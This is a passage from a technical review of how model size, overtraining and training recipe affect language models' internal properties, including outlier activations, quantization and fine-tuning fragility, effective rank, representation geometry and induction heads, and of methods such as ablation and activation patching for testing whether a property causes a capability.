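*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters that split the hidden state into separate channels. The models performed about as well as standard ones. Despite their small size and changed design, they still formed a massive activation at the first token, inside the channel meant to be protected. Encouraging sparsity in that channel made the activation larger.

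Outlier activations may form partly because they are useful. In the attention step of each layer, a model combines information from earlier tokens using weights that must add up to one. When no earlier token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token, known as an attention sink. Massive activations help mark this token. McClendon and colleagues recount that these activations don't form when designers give the attention step an explicit bias term to use instead. This would explain why removing outliers from a trained model can wreck it, even though a model trained differently can do without them.

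Raman and colleagues found that massive activations first appear in a feed-forward part near the start of the network, and that later layers mostly pass them on. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) links them to the feed-forward and normalisation weights of one layer. Normalisation rescales the hidden state before each main step of the calculation.

He et al. tested the effect of normalisation by removing it and stabilising training in other ways. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is 1 if all dimensions are equally active and equals the number of dimensions if a single one dominates. At 1.2 billion parameters, models with and without normalisation both reached a perplexity of 13.9, but kurtosis was up to 10,000 times lower without it. The two models have the same size and perplexity, so neither property explains the difference in kurtosis.

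The optimizer also affects outliers. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, which seems to encourage large values in individual dimensions. He et al. found fewer outliers with optimizers that don't treat each weight separately, and the model from Park et al. fits this explanation.

McClendon and colleagues studied weight decay in a 51-million-parameter model and in the released Pythia models. When they continued training from near the peak, the typical activation kept growing without weight decay but shrank by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation's peak height was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay. If this held for much larger models, the hundredfold difference between Ahmadian and colleagues' weight-decay settings would change the peak about tenfold, in the direction that matches their rounding results.

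Size may still play a part. In the Pythia models, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rises with model size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, although the larger models are also more capable. Training also matters at a fixed size. In Pythia-410M, which saw about 730 tokens per parameter, the largest ratio between neighbouring values in the ranking grew from about 1 to about 17 during training. Which dimensions have outliers depends on chance, since three runs with different random seeds had none of their top three dimensions in common. Researchers should therefore compare the strength of outliers across models, not which dimensions they occupy.

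Of the three explanations, the evidence best supports data and recipe, specifically the recipe. Ahmadian and colleagues and He and colleagues changed outliers or rounding damage while keeping the training data the same. Capability can't be the main cause, since models with equal performance differed greatly. When the recipe is fixed, larger models often have stronger outliers, but these comparisons don't separate size from the capability that comes with it.

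## What training past the optimum changes inside a small model

Using an overtrained small model to separate size from capability assumes that long training makes the model more capable and changes nothing else. If long training also changes the model in other ways, those changes could explain why the new small model differs from the old large one. The early-stopped model can't rule this out, because its training was also shorter.

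There is fairly good evidence that long training makes small models easier to damage. The evidence that it changes their internal geometry is harder to interpret, mostly because so much of it comes from the Pythia suite, whose smallest models are also the most overtrained.

### Rounding the weights to a few bits

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports how much a model's loss rises when researchers round its weights to 2, 3 or 4 bits. The activations keep their full precision, unlike in the 8-bit experiments on outlier activations. The researchers took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and rounded them with GPTQ, a widely used method. They stopped at 206 billion training tokens, about two-thirds of the way through the run, because the text probably repeats after that. The results fit this formula:

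ΔL = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967)

ΔL is the rise in loss in nats per token, P is the number of bits per weight, and N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables. Doubling the training tokens increases ΔL by 44%, and doubling the parameters reduces it by 14%. Going from 4 bits per weight to 3 makes ΔL almost five times as large.

The proposed explanation is that weights change a lot between checkpoints early in training, so the model has to work with imprecise values. Late in training they change very little, often only in the third or fourth decimal place, and the model comes to depend on those small differences. Rounding the weights at that point changes them more than recent training did. It does the most harm to a small model trained on a lot of text, because such a model has few parameters and already uses their precision.

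The formula applies to the GPT-3 example, in which the published Chinchilla constants predict the same loss for a 175-billion-parameter model and an overtrained 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted rise in loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old large | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.025 |
| Old small | 8 billion | 300 billion | 0.051 |
| New small | 8 billion | 2.6 trillion | 0.159 |

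After rounding, the new small model would be about 0.13 nats worse than the old large one, so two models that match at 16 bits may not match at 4. Researchers who round models to fit them into memory should check the match at the precision they use.

Suppose the property of interest is robustness to rounding. Rounding damages the new small model 6.2 times as much as the old large one. Its smaller size accounts for a factor of 2.0, and its longer training for the other factor of 3.1. A three-model comparison would attribute robustness to size, because the new small model is even less robust than the old small one.

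These figures extrapolate the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to. The researchers also fitted the same form separately to Llama and Qwen models, so the Pythia constants may not apply to other families. The direction of the effect is more credible than its exact size. The trend was almost the same with two other rounding methods and on a second test text.

### Whether size protects a model

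*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* concludes that rounding the weights does less damage to larger models, which is true when the models are trained on the same amount of text. But if the number of training tokens, D, is 20 times the number of parameters, N, as in the Chinchilla recipe, the paper's formula makes the damage proportional to N^0.30, so it roughly doubles for a model ten times as large.

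The paper's predictions show the same reversal. They give the number of training tokens at which rounding to 4 bits would raise the loss by 0.2 nats, enough to cut the typical probability of the correct token by almost a fifth.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,440 |
| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 640 |
| 70 billion | 17.3 trillion | 250 |
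| 405 billion | 48.5 trillion | 120 |

A larger model can train on more tokens before it becomes this fragile, but on fewer tokens per parameter. So whether larger models are more robust depends on whether the models are compared at the same number of tokens or the same number of tokens per parameter.

The learning rate also falls during a run, which confounds comparisons between checkpoints. Smaller updates would make the weights change less even if the amount of text had no effect of its own.

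### Fine-tuning after long training

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar fragility when they trained models further. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, using a public dataset of human preferences. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs.

The base model kept improving until pre-training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after both were fine-tuned, the final model did worse than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on several standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through pre-training.

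A difference of 2 or 3% is small, and these checkpoints also differ in learning rate. Springer and colleagues removed that confound by training models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each run had its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero by the end. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the final weights.

In a model with 30 million parameters, the same amount of noise raised perplexity more the longer the model had trained. The trend is stronger in loss, because a given rise in loss adds less perplexity when the model's perplexity starts lower. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. The researchers call this growing sensitivity "progressive sensitivity".

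Longer training lowers the loss of the unmodified model but increases the harm from any later change to the weights. At first the improvement is larger, but past some number of tokens the added harm outweighs it, and further pre-training makes the modified model worse. This happens earlier when the modification is larger.

These runs are better evidence than the OLMo checkpoints that long training itself causes the fragility, and they make a similar explanation of the rounding results more believable. But the models are very small. The 30-million-parameter model was trained on between about 130 and 4,300 tokens per parameter, ratios similar to those of recent small models, but it is much smaller than they are.

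The result seems to conflict with the finding by Liu, Xie and colleagues that continued training made models flatter, so that small changes to the weights did less harm, but the conditions in the two studies differed. Liu's models had almost reached the lowest possible loss on artificial text, while Springer's were still improving on web text. The flatness measure also covers only very small changes, whereas the noise in Springer's study was large enough to do visible damage. Long training might well make a model more fragile in one situation and less fragile in the other, so a researcher can't assume which effect it will have.

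This fragility complicates the advice to give both models in a matched pair the same task training before the test used to match them. The training may damage the overtrained model's other abilities more, so its score afterward could understate what it could do before the training. It would help to measure both models' loss on ordinary text before and after the task training, and to use a lower learning rate if the small model's loss rises more.

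If removing a set of weights to test a mechanism harms the new small model more than the old large one, the mechanism may be more important in the small model, or the small model may be more sensitive to any change in its weights. Random changes of the same size as the removal would show how much damage to expect in each model.

### Small models that get worse late in training

Some small models lose performance towards the end of pre-training, even without later modification. This decline, called saturation, occurs in Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. It differs from the saturation regime that Du and colleagues described, which occurs near the minimum possible loss.

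One explanation involves the softmax bottleneck, a limit in the last step of the network. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. In Pythia-70M, the hidden state has 512 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the scores can vary in at most 512 independent ways, although the true probabilities may vary in many more.

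Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, credit Godey and colleagues (2024) with linking saturation to this bottleneck. On that account, models whose hidden states have fewer than about 1,000 dimensions can't represent the probabilities well enough, and late in training their output representations become too similar to one another.

Researchers often measure this kind of collapse by effective rank, the number of directions that a matrix uses to a meaningful extent. They divide each singular value (the strength of the matrix along one direction) by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then calculate:

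effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because one direction dominates. Dividing the effective rank by its largest possible value allows comparisons between models of different widths.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues applied this measure to the weights inside each layer of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also used CKA to compare each layer's activations during training with those at the end. After 20% of training, the similarity was 0.7 to 0.8 in the largest model and about 0.5 in the two smallest. The effective rank of the weights settled early in the larger models but kept falling in the smaller ones. Attention layers with a high effective rank tended to settle early.

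The researchers describe this link as purely correlational. CKA can also be higher in wider models for reasons unrelated to learning. After 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had seen about 21 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla amount, while the 70-million-parameter model had seen about 860. So for most of the time its weights kept losing rank, the small model was far past its compute optimum.

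### A small model that doesn't saturate

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models have to saturate. They trained an OLMo-style model with 14 million parameters to match Pythia-14M. The only difference in architecture was that its attention and feed-forward steps ran one after the other instead of in parallel.

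Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. The OLMo version showed neither change. Narrow hidden states and extremely long training together are therefore not enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel design causes it but didn't confirm this. With only two models compared, some smaller difference between the runs could also explain the result.

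They also trained an OLMo-14M model on 8 billion tokens in small batches, which gave it a very low effective rank, and its loss didn't rise either. They conclude that low rank alone doesn't cause saturation. But this model saw only about 570 tokens per parameter, compared with about 21,000 for Pythia-14M, which weakens the evidence. A low rank might still do harm in a much longer run.

The wider experiment included 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables, trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. Models of the same size and nearly the same loss often had very different effective ranks. Among those with 4 million parameters and a loss of about 6.5, the rank of the unembedding matrix varied from around 10% to 80% of its maximum, a range that neither size nor capability can explain. Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised the rank without reliably improving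 the loss.

Models trained on more tokens had higher ranks, but they also had larger batches, because Kulkarni and colleagues gave every model in this comparison the same number of training steps. Larger batches raise the rank by themselves, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of extra text, even though it seems to contradict the idea that overtraining causes collapse.

Among the same models, the 4-million-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens did worse after GPTQ rounding than versions trained on less text. Some models with weak weight decay performed well before rounding and very badly afterwards. The training recipe therefore also affects fragility, so rounding may damage two small models by different amounts even if they have the same size, loss and number of training tokens.

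### Phases of expansion and contraction

The geometry of hidden states also changes during training, and not always in one direction. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They calculated the effective rank of the final hidden states, using the variance along each direction in place of singular values.

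They found three phases:

1. While the learning rate is still rising, the hidden states collapse onto a few directions.
2. They then spread out, and the effective rank grows two- to threefold. The model's predictions become more similar to those of a simple program that counts short word sequences in the training text.
3. The hidden states contract again, keeping most of their variance in the strongest directions. Accuracy on TriviaQA rises mainly in this phase.

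The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so it did not show these changes. The phases also appeared in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and in Pythia-12B, which was trained on only 25 tokens per parameter, so they don't require large size or overtraining. Extra training may add phases, since OLMo-2 7B seems to expand and contract again late in its run of about 4 trillion tokens.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a simplified model with a linear network and a softmax output. All three appeared only when some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Real language models of any size meet both conditions. The links with memorisation and TriviaQA are correlations over time, so something else that changes during training could explain them.

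This is a problem for any comparison based on effective rank or a similar measure. An old large model trained on two tokens per parameter may have stopped in a different phase from a new small model trained on 2,000, and their effective ranks could differ two- or threefold as a result. Measuring several checkpoints of the new model would show whether its rank was still changing, but many old models have no public checkpoints. Researchers should also use base models if they can, because Li and colleagues found that instruction tuning tends to expand the hidden states again and one kind of reinforcement learning contracts them.

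### The token ratio in Pythia

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, a May 2026 preprint by Xu, reports that the distances between hidden states reflect the directions the unembedding matrix uses to make predictions more than they reflect random sets of directions. This held in seven Pythia models and three from other families. But Pythia models with hidden states of up to 1,024 dimensions gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, while those with at least 2,048 kept it.

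Xu attributes the loss of alignment to limited capacity. A few dominant directions in the small models move away from those the unembedding uses and hide the remaining structure. Removing these dominant directions restores the alignment.

Alignment fell in the small models while their loss was still improving, whereas a simple capability explanation predicts that alignment would increase. The remaining explanations are size and length of training, which can't be separated in Pythia. The developers trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, so a model's size determines its number of tokens per parameter.

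| Model | Width | Tokens per parameter | Late-layer alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 4,300 | lost |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 1,900 | lost |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 730 | lost |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 300 | kept |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 210 | kept |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 110 | kept |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 43 | kept |

The table fits perfectly with a rule that models narrower than about 1,500 lose alignment, and equally well with a rule that models lose it somewhere between 300 and 730 tokens per parameter. The comparison shows that larger models keep more alignment when all of them train on 300 billion tokens. It doesn't show that a small model would lose alignment after a shorter run, or that a large one would keep it through a much longer one. The saturation results don't separate width from tokens per parameter either, because the Pythia models narrower than 1,000 also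 have the most tokens per parameter.

The three models from other families could help, but the abstract doesn't name them or give their results separately. In November, Xu (2026) replaced the preprint with a rewritten paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, which uses the same seven Pythia models together with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. If these are also the three from May, all three are at least 2,048 wide. Llama-3.1-8B would be especially useful, because Meta trained its close predecessor on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Pythia-160M. If the much wider Llama model has kept its late-layer alignment, a high ratio isn't enough to destroy it, though the two models also differ in data and training recipe.

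The main text of the new version no longer makes the claim about size, and it gives a reason to be careful with measures based on distance. Xu changed the final hidden state along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. Compared with random changes of the same length, these changes moved the scores for the whole vocabulary less but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average, because the most likely tokens differ from each other along these directions. Two hidden states can therefore be close together and still lead to different predictions. The result held in all ten models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, so this internal property seems to need neither a large model nor an overtrained one.

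Two new training runs would separate the effect of width from the effect of the token ratio in the May result. The table lists them with the existing models on either side of the divide.

| | About 300 tokens per parameter | About 730 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, width 1,024 | new run on 123 billion tokens | Pythia-410M: lost |
| 1 billion parameters, width 2,048 | Pythia-1B: kept | new run on 730 billion tokens |

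If width determines the outcome, the new small model will lose alignment and the new large one will keep it, while the reverse will happen if the ratio determines it. Each run would need a learning-rate schedule fitted to its length. By the 6 × N × D estimate, the smaller run would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations and the larger one about 4.4 × 10²¹. The larger run would need more text than Pythia's training set contains, or it would have to repeat the same documents three or four times.

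Existing checkpoints allow a rougher version of the test. Pythia-410M passed 300 tokens per parameter after 123 billion tokens, although its learning rate was still fairly high at that point. OLMo-1B is as wide as Pythia-1B but was trained on about ten times as many tokens per parameter. If OLMo-1B's late layers lost alignment during training, width alone doesn't prevent that loss.

Neither approach separates width from the total number of parameters, since wider models usually have more parameters. The released model collection *grad bottleneck 2B* comes closer. It contains versions of a 2-billion-parameter model whose last step can use between 32 and 4,096 dimensions, with checkpoints at matching token counts. If only the versions with a narrow last step lost alignment, the softmax bottleneck would be a better explanation than size. However, these models were trained on relatively little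 text, so they can't show what a narrow last step does during very long training.

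## Controlled training runs and tests of cause

Researchers who train their own models can choose model size and the amount of training text independently, as in the two extra runs proposed for the Pythia comparison. A set of such runs can show what an internal property depends on, but not whether it makes a model more capable, because the property and capability may simply appear together. To test that, researchers have to change the property itself and see whether performance changes.

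### Varying size and text on one corpus

The simplest design is to train models of several sizes on several amounts of text, all with one corpus and one recipe. Some models of different sizes will then match in capability. For example, with 10²¹ operations of training compute each, the published Chinchilla constants give a predicted loss of about 2.37 both for a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on 278 billion tokens and for one with 5.7 billion parameters, more than nine times the size, trained on 29 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss at each level of compute is lowest at an intermediate model size, and these two models fall on either side of it.

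These two models still differ in training length, at about 460 tokens per parameter for the small one and 5 for the large one, so the researcher also needs the small model trained on 29 billion tokens and the large one trained on 278 billion. The researcher can then measure the effect of size by comparing models trained on the same number of tokens, and the effect of more text by comparing models of the same size.

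The effect of capability is harder to isolate because, with a fixed corpus and recipe, model size and training length determine the loss apart from chance variation. A researcher therefore can't change the loss while keeping both constant, but can compare models of different sizes that reach the same loss. A property that follows capability should be about equally strong in all of them. If it varies with size or training length, loss alone doesn't explain it.

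### Room for rare features

Huang and colleagues' toy model shows how size and data can have the same effect on an internal property. It learns 32 tasks at once, each of which requires calculating certain numbers from a random input of 1,024 numbers. All the tasks share one hidden layer, whose width limits how many features the model can keep. The model should keep the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's strength.

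In an invented case, a model is trained on two tasks, each with features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If the rare task makes up 5% of the data, its main feature has a utility of 0.05. Four features of the common task have higher utilities (0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06), so the model needs a width of five to learn anything about the rare task. If the rare task's share rises to 15%, only two common features rank higher, and the model needs a width of only three. A researcher who found the rare feature in one model but not in another couldn't tell from this alone whether the first was wider or was trained on the task more often.

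The trained toy models followed this ranking closely. Training the narrow models ten times longer, for a million steps, didn't help them learn the tasks they had left out, so overtraining doesn't make up for small size in this setting.

Huang and colleagues explain this by interference between tasks. A narrow model learns a little from each example of a rare task, but training on the common tasks then changes the same parameters and undoes that learning before the next example arrives. A wide model has already learned the common tasks well, so further training on them hardly changes it. To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then gave the model a larger batch of examples to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Longer gaps harmed narrow models much more than wide ones.

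The toy model is linear and has one hidden layer, so it may exaggerate the competition. Real language models seem able to represent more features in a hidden state than it has dimensions.

### Artificial tasks in real training text

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo models at five sizes, labeled 4 million to 4 billion parameters (actually 7 million to 4.7 billion). All but the smallest have 16 layers, so they differ in size mostly because of width. The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens of the same web-based corpus, in the same order, with examples of an artificial task inserted.

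Each task uses 100 randomly chosen words to stand for the numbers 0 to 99, and the model is not given the mapping. In the comparison task, the model receives two of these words and has to predict one of two further words, depending on whether the first number is smaller than the second. In modular addition, it has to predict the word for the sum of the two numbers, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 99. The researchers used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing, so a model cannot pass the test just by memorising the training pairs.

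The experiments varied how often a task appeared, from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one every ten batches. At one example per batch, a full run would include each training pair about ten times. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. On modular addition, even they had to see the task often enough to go from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

### Finding the feature a model uses

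A simple classifier can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. Huang and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the hidden state that affect the model's answers in a predictable way. For the comparison task, it works roughly like this:

1. Choose two pairs of words, called the base and the source. Suppose the base pair stands for 20 and 50, and the source pair begins with the word for 80.
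2. Run the model on both pairs and record the hidden state at the first word of each.
3. Choose a direction v of length 1. Replace the base state's value along v with the source's value and leave the rest alone: h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.
4. Let the model continue from the new state. If v carries the number, the model should answer as if it were comparing 80 with 50.
5. Adjust v until the model gives the expected answer as often as possible over many such examples.

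Using 1,000 examples, the researchers found a single direction in the first layer that produced the expected answer 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the model represents the order of the 100 words along that direction and uses it to compare them.

They ran this search on models that had clearly learned the task, and used simpler measures to compare all the models. On the comparison task, they tested how well a linear formula could recover the order from the 50 strongest directions in the hidden state. On the addition task, they looked for Fourier modes, wave-like patterns that networks often use to add numbers that wrap around. Both features became stronger as the task became more frequent with size fixed at 1 billion parameters, and as size increased with frequency fixed. Models with stronger features also did better on the test pairs.

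The evidence across sizes is therefore correlational, even though the search was causal. A small model could in principle use a different feature that these measures miss. The Fourier measure also adds up the patterns found in every layer, which tends to lower the score of the smallest model because it has only eight layers.

### Rare tasks at equal loss

Huang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at the same loss on ordinary web text. When each batch included 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task, models of all sizes had about the same task loss. With only one example per batch, the larger models did better on the task even at matched web-text loss, while the smaller ones levelled off one after another.

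This fits the single curves that Du and colleagues found for common benchmarks, and it suggests that such curves fail for rare tasks. Models with the same general loss should be about equally good at frequent tasks, but the larger model may be able to do more of the rare ones. A property tied to a rare task could then follow size even among models with equal loss. That is a prediction, because Huang and colleagues reported task performance in this comparison, not the strength of the internal features.

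### Interference in small models

Huang and colleagues looked for interference in the OLMo models by comparing gradients, the adjustments to the weights computed from each batch of text. They inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and examined the neurons most involved in the task. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the adjustments from ordinary text and those that would improve the task.

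In the 1-billion-parameter model, this similarity averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, varying widely from batch to batch. Training on ordinary text thus kept disturbing the weights that the small model needed for the task.

Part of this difference would arise without any learning, because the cosine between random directions gets closer to zero as the number of dimensions grows. The larger model's hidden state is about 11 times as wide, so if the researchers compared equal numbers of neurons, chance alone would make the small model's spread about 3.3 times the larger model's. The observed ratio was about 4.5. The gradients alone are therefore weak evidence that larger models learn to keep tasks apart. The explanation could still be right, since having more dimensions may be how larger models avoid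 interference.

Changing the gap between examples tests the interference explanation more directly. When the researchers inserted the same total number of examples in larger, less frequent groups, the OLMo models learned the task less well, as the explanation predicts.

Huang and colleagues state that they did not test overtrained language models, but their 20-million-parameter model was overtrained by tokens per parameter, since 210 billion tokens is about 7,300 per parameter. Their 1-billion-parameter model saw only about 160 tokens per parameter. None of their models resembles the overtrained ones in a capability-matched comparison, which have billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. An overtrained model of that size might learn a rare task if it saw enough examples, or it might keep forgetting the task as the toy model does.

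### Fitting a property to size and tokens

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measured internal properties across a grid of model sizes and token counts. They work for Guide Labs, which builds models designed to be interpretable, so the company is reporting on its own models. Just before its output, each model has a module that expresses the hidden state as a combination of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, further concepts that the model learns by itself, and a remainder.

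The researchers trained two families of these models at four levels of compute, with four to six sizes at each level. One family predicts the next token as usual, and the other fills in masked tokens. All runs in this set used the same text, and each ended with its own reduction in learning rate, which avoids the usual problem with mid-run checkpoints. They then fitted each property m in two ways:

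m = e ± A/C^β

m = e ± (A₁/N^α + A₂/D^β)

C is training compute, e is the value that m approaches with unlimited training, and the other constants differ between the formulas. The first formula explained 49% to 75% of the variance (R²), and the second explained 62% to 94%. The second has five adjustable constants instead of three, so it should fit somewhat better anyway. But with about 20 models, two useless constants would typically add only 3 to 6 percentage points, and the actual gains were 12 to 39 points. How a developer divides compute between model size and amount of training text therefore seems to matter for these properties.

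The table gives the four properties and the predictions for Steerling-8B, a much larger model from the masked-token family.

| Property | Depends mostly on | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | size | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and discovered concepts | size | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
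| Share of the output explained by concepts | both | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between concepts and their labels, from 1 to 5 | tokens | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Near the compute optimum, shifting a little compute from tokens to parameters hardly changes the loss, so a property that follows loss should hardly change either. Two of these properties improved mainly with size and one mainly with tokens, so loss alone can't explain all of them.

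The better fit didn't lead to better predictions overall. The formula with size and tokens predicted an overlap of 0.62 for Steerling-8B, and the actual value was two and a half times as high (lower is better). Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents this formula as an improvement and reports that the overlap was better than predicted, which is true only of the prediction from compute. Steerling-8B also trained on a different mixture, with code, mathematics and synthetic text, so the training data may account for some of the error.

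The results may not apply to ordinary models. Training explicitly rewarded all four properties except the match with labels. The concept list also stays the same length at every model size, and the module holds about 89% of the parameters in a model with around 10 million. Larger models may separate concepts better mainly because the same list takes up a smaller share of their capacity.

### Removing a mechanism

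None of these experiments changes an internal property of a model while holding its size and training text fixed. Suppose a large model scores 70% on a task and a small one scores 50%. If the property explains the gap, removing it from the large model should lower its score, and adding it to the small model should raise its score. If the gap is still 20 points after both changes, it must have some other cause.

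Even an accurate reading of the property doesn't show that it causes the model's behavior. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that interventions failed to correct errors in Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

The most direct intervention is ablation, or switching off part of a trained model. The standard example involves attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model reads the first part of the name again, an induction head makes the rest of the name more likely.

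*In-context learning* means using examples or other information in the prompt without changing the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that removing the induction heads from small models with attention but no feed-forward layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers considered the evidence for models with feed-forward layers only suggestive, because other parts of the model can hide a head's importance.

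Repeating an ablation at several sizes shows whether models of different sizes depend on the same part. Huang and colleagues disabled feed-forward layers one at a time in three OLMo models. Disabling the first layer had the largest effect on the comparison task in all three, although the models differed in how well they had learned the task.

The result can also depend on the model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with ones that gained layers during training or passed text through some layers more than once. The experiments removed either induction heads or function-vector heads, which carry information about the task shown by a prompt's examples. Function-vector heads mattered in every model, but to a degree that varied with both model and size. Models with added or repeated layers relied more on induction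 heads than ordinary models did.

To compare ablations across sizes, researchers should remove the same share of heads from each model, since larger models usually have more heads. Removing random heads as well would control for general fragility, as described earlier.

### Moving activations between runs

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. It can show whether a signal is enough to produce an effect, while ablation shows whether the model depends on that signal. Distributed alignment search is a precise form of patching that replaces only the values along chosen directions.

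*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used patching to study how induction heads form. An induction head needs information about which token came before each earlier token, and heads in previous layers provide it. The researchers took the output of one such layer from a 1-billion-parameter model at training step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model.

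Each head's score, from 0 to 1, measured how strongly it attended to the token that followed an earlier match. The patch raised the highest score from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most also ranked among the strongest induction heads at the end of training, so some heads seem to have a slight tendency towards this role from the start. The effect is small compared with the scores of the strongest trained heads, which are above 0.8, and the experiment used only one model size.

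Patching hidden states between a large and a small model is difficult because the states have different widths. A researcher with a capability-matched pair can instead patch between two texts within each model, then compare how often the patch changes each model's answer as expected.

### Training with or without the property

An ablation can show that a trained model depends on a property, but another model might learn the same ability without it. This seems to be true of outlier activations, as described earlier. To test whether an ability requires the property, researchers need to train a model that never develops it.

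Şahin and colleagues did this for induction heads. During training, they ignored prediction errors wherever the model could have predicted the next token correctly by copying what followed an earlier pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. As a control, they ignored errors at the same number of randomly chosen positions. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the control with 93.5%, but the model with suppressed copying reached only 13.3%. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had at some point scored above 80% as induction heads, compared with one in the suppressed model.

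The researchers then used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer rather than just copy it. For example, after seeing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", it should complete "Egypt" with "Cairo". Some of the tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may appear among the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second version that left out examples containing the correct answer.

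| Parameters | Version of the tasks | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion | answer not among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion | standard | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion | answer not among the examples | 18.4% | 30.3% |

Suppressing copying did little or no harm to average performance at either size, and it helped when the answer was missing from the examples. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for these tasks. They still matter for copying, since the suppressed 1-billion-parameter model did worse on nearly all tasks where the answer was in the prompt.

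The improvement is harder to explain because the new method also concentrated training on text the models couldn't predict by copying, which could improve their answers whether or not they had induction heads. Training interventions often have such side effects. At step 5,000, the suppressed model's general loss was 3.76, against 2.67 for the ordinary one, so a researcher who compared them only by loss would see a bad mismatch.

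Researchers can also try to produce a property. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used a very small model described by 19 quantities and allowed only the three that make up an induction head to change. The head still formed, slightly sooner than usual. In larger models, researchers may be able to produce a property by changing the training data. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that the formation of induction heads depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the second token follows the first. They could predict when the heads form from the batch size and context length, regardless of model size.

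When Huang and colleagues made the comparison task more frequent in the training data, both the internal feature and the score improved. But the extra examples trained the model on the task directly, so the feature may not have caused the higher score. To show that it did, researchers would need to produce the feature without training on the task, or remove it afterwards and check that the gain disappears.

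### When nothing changes

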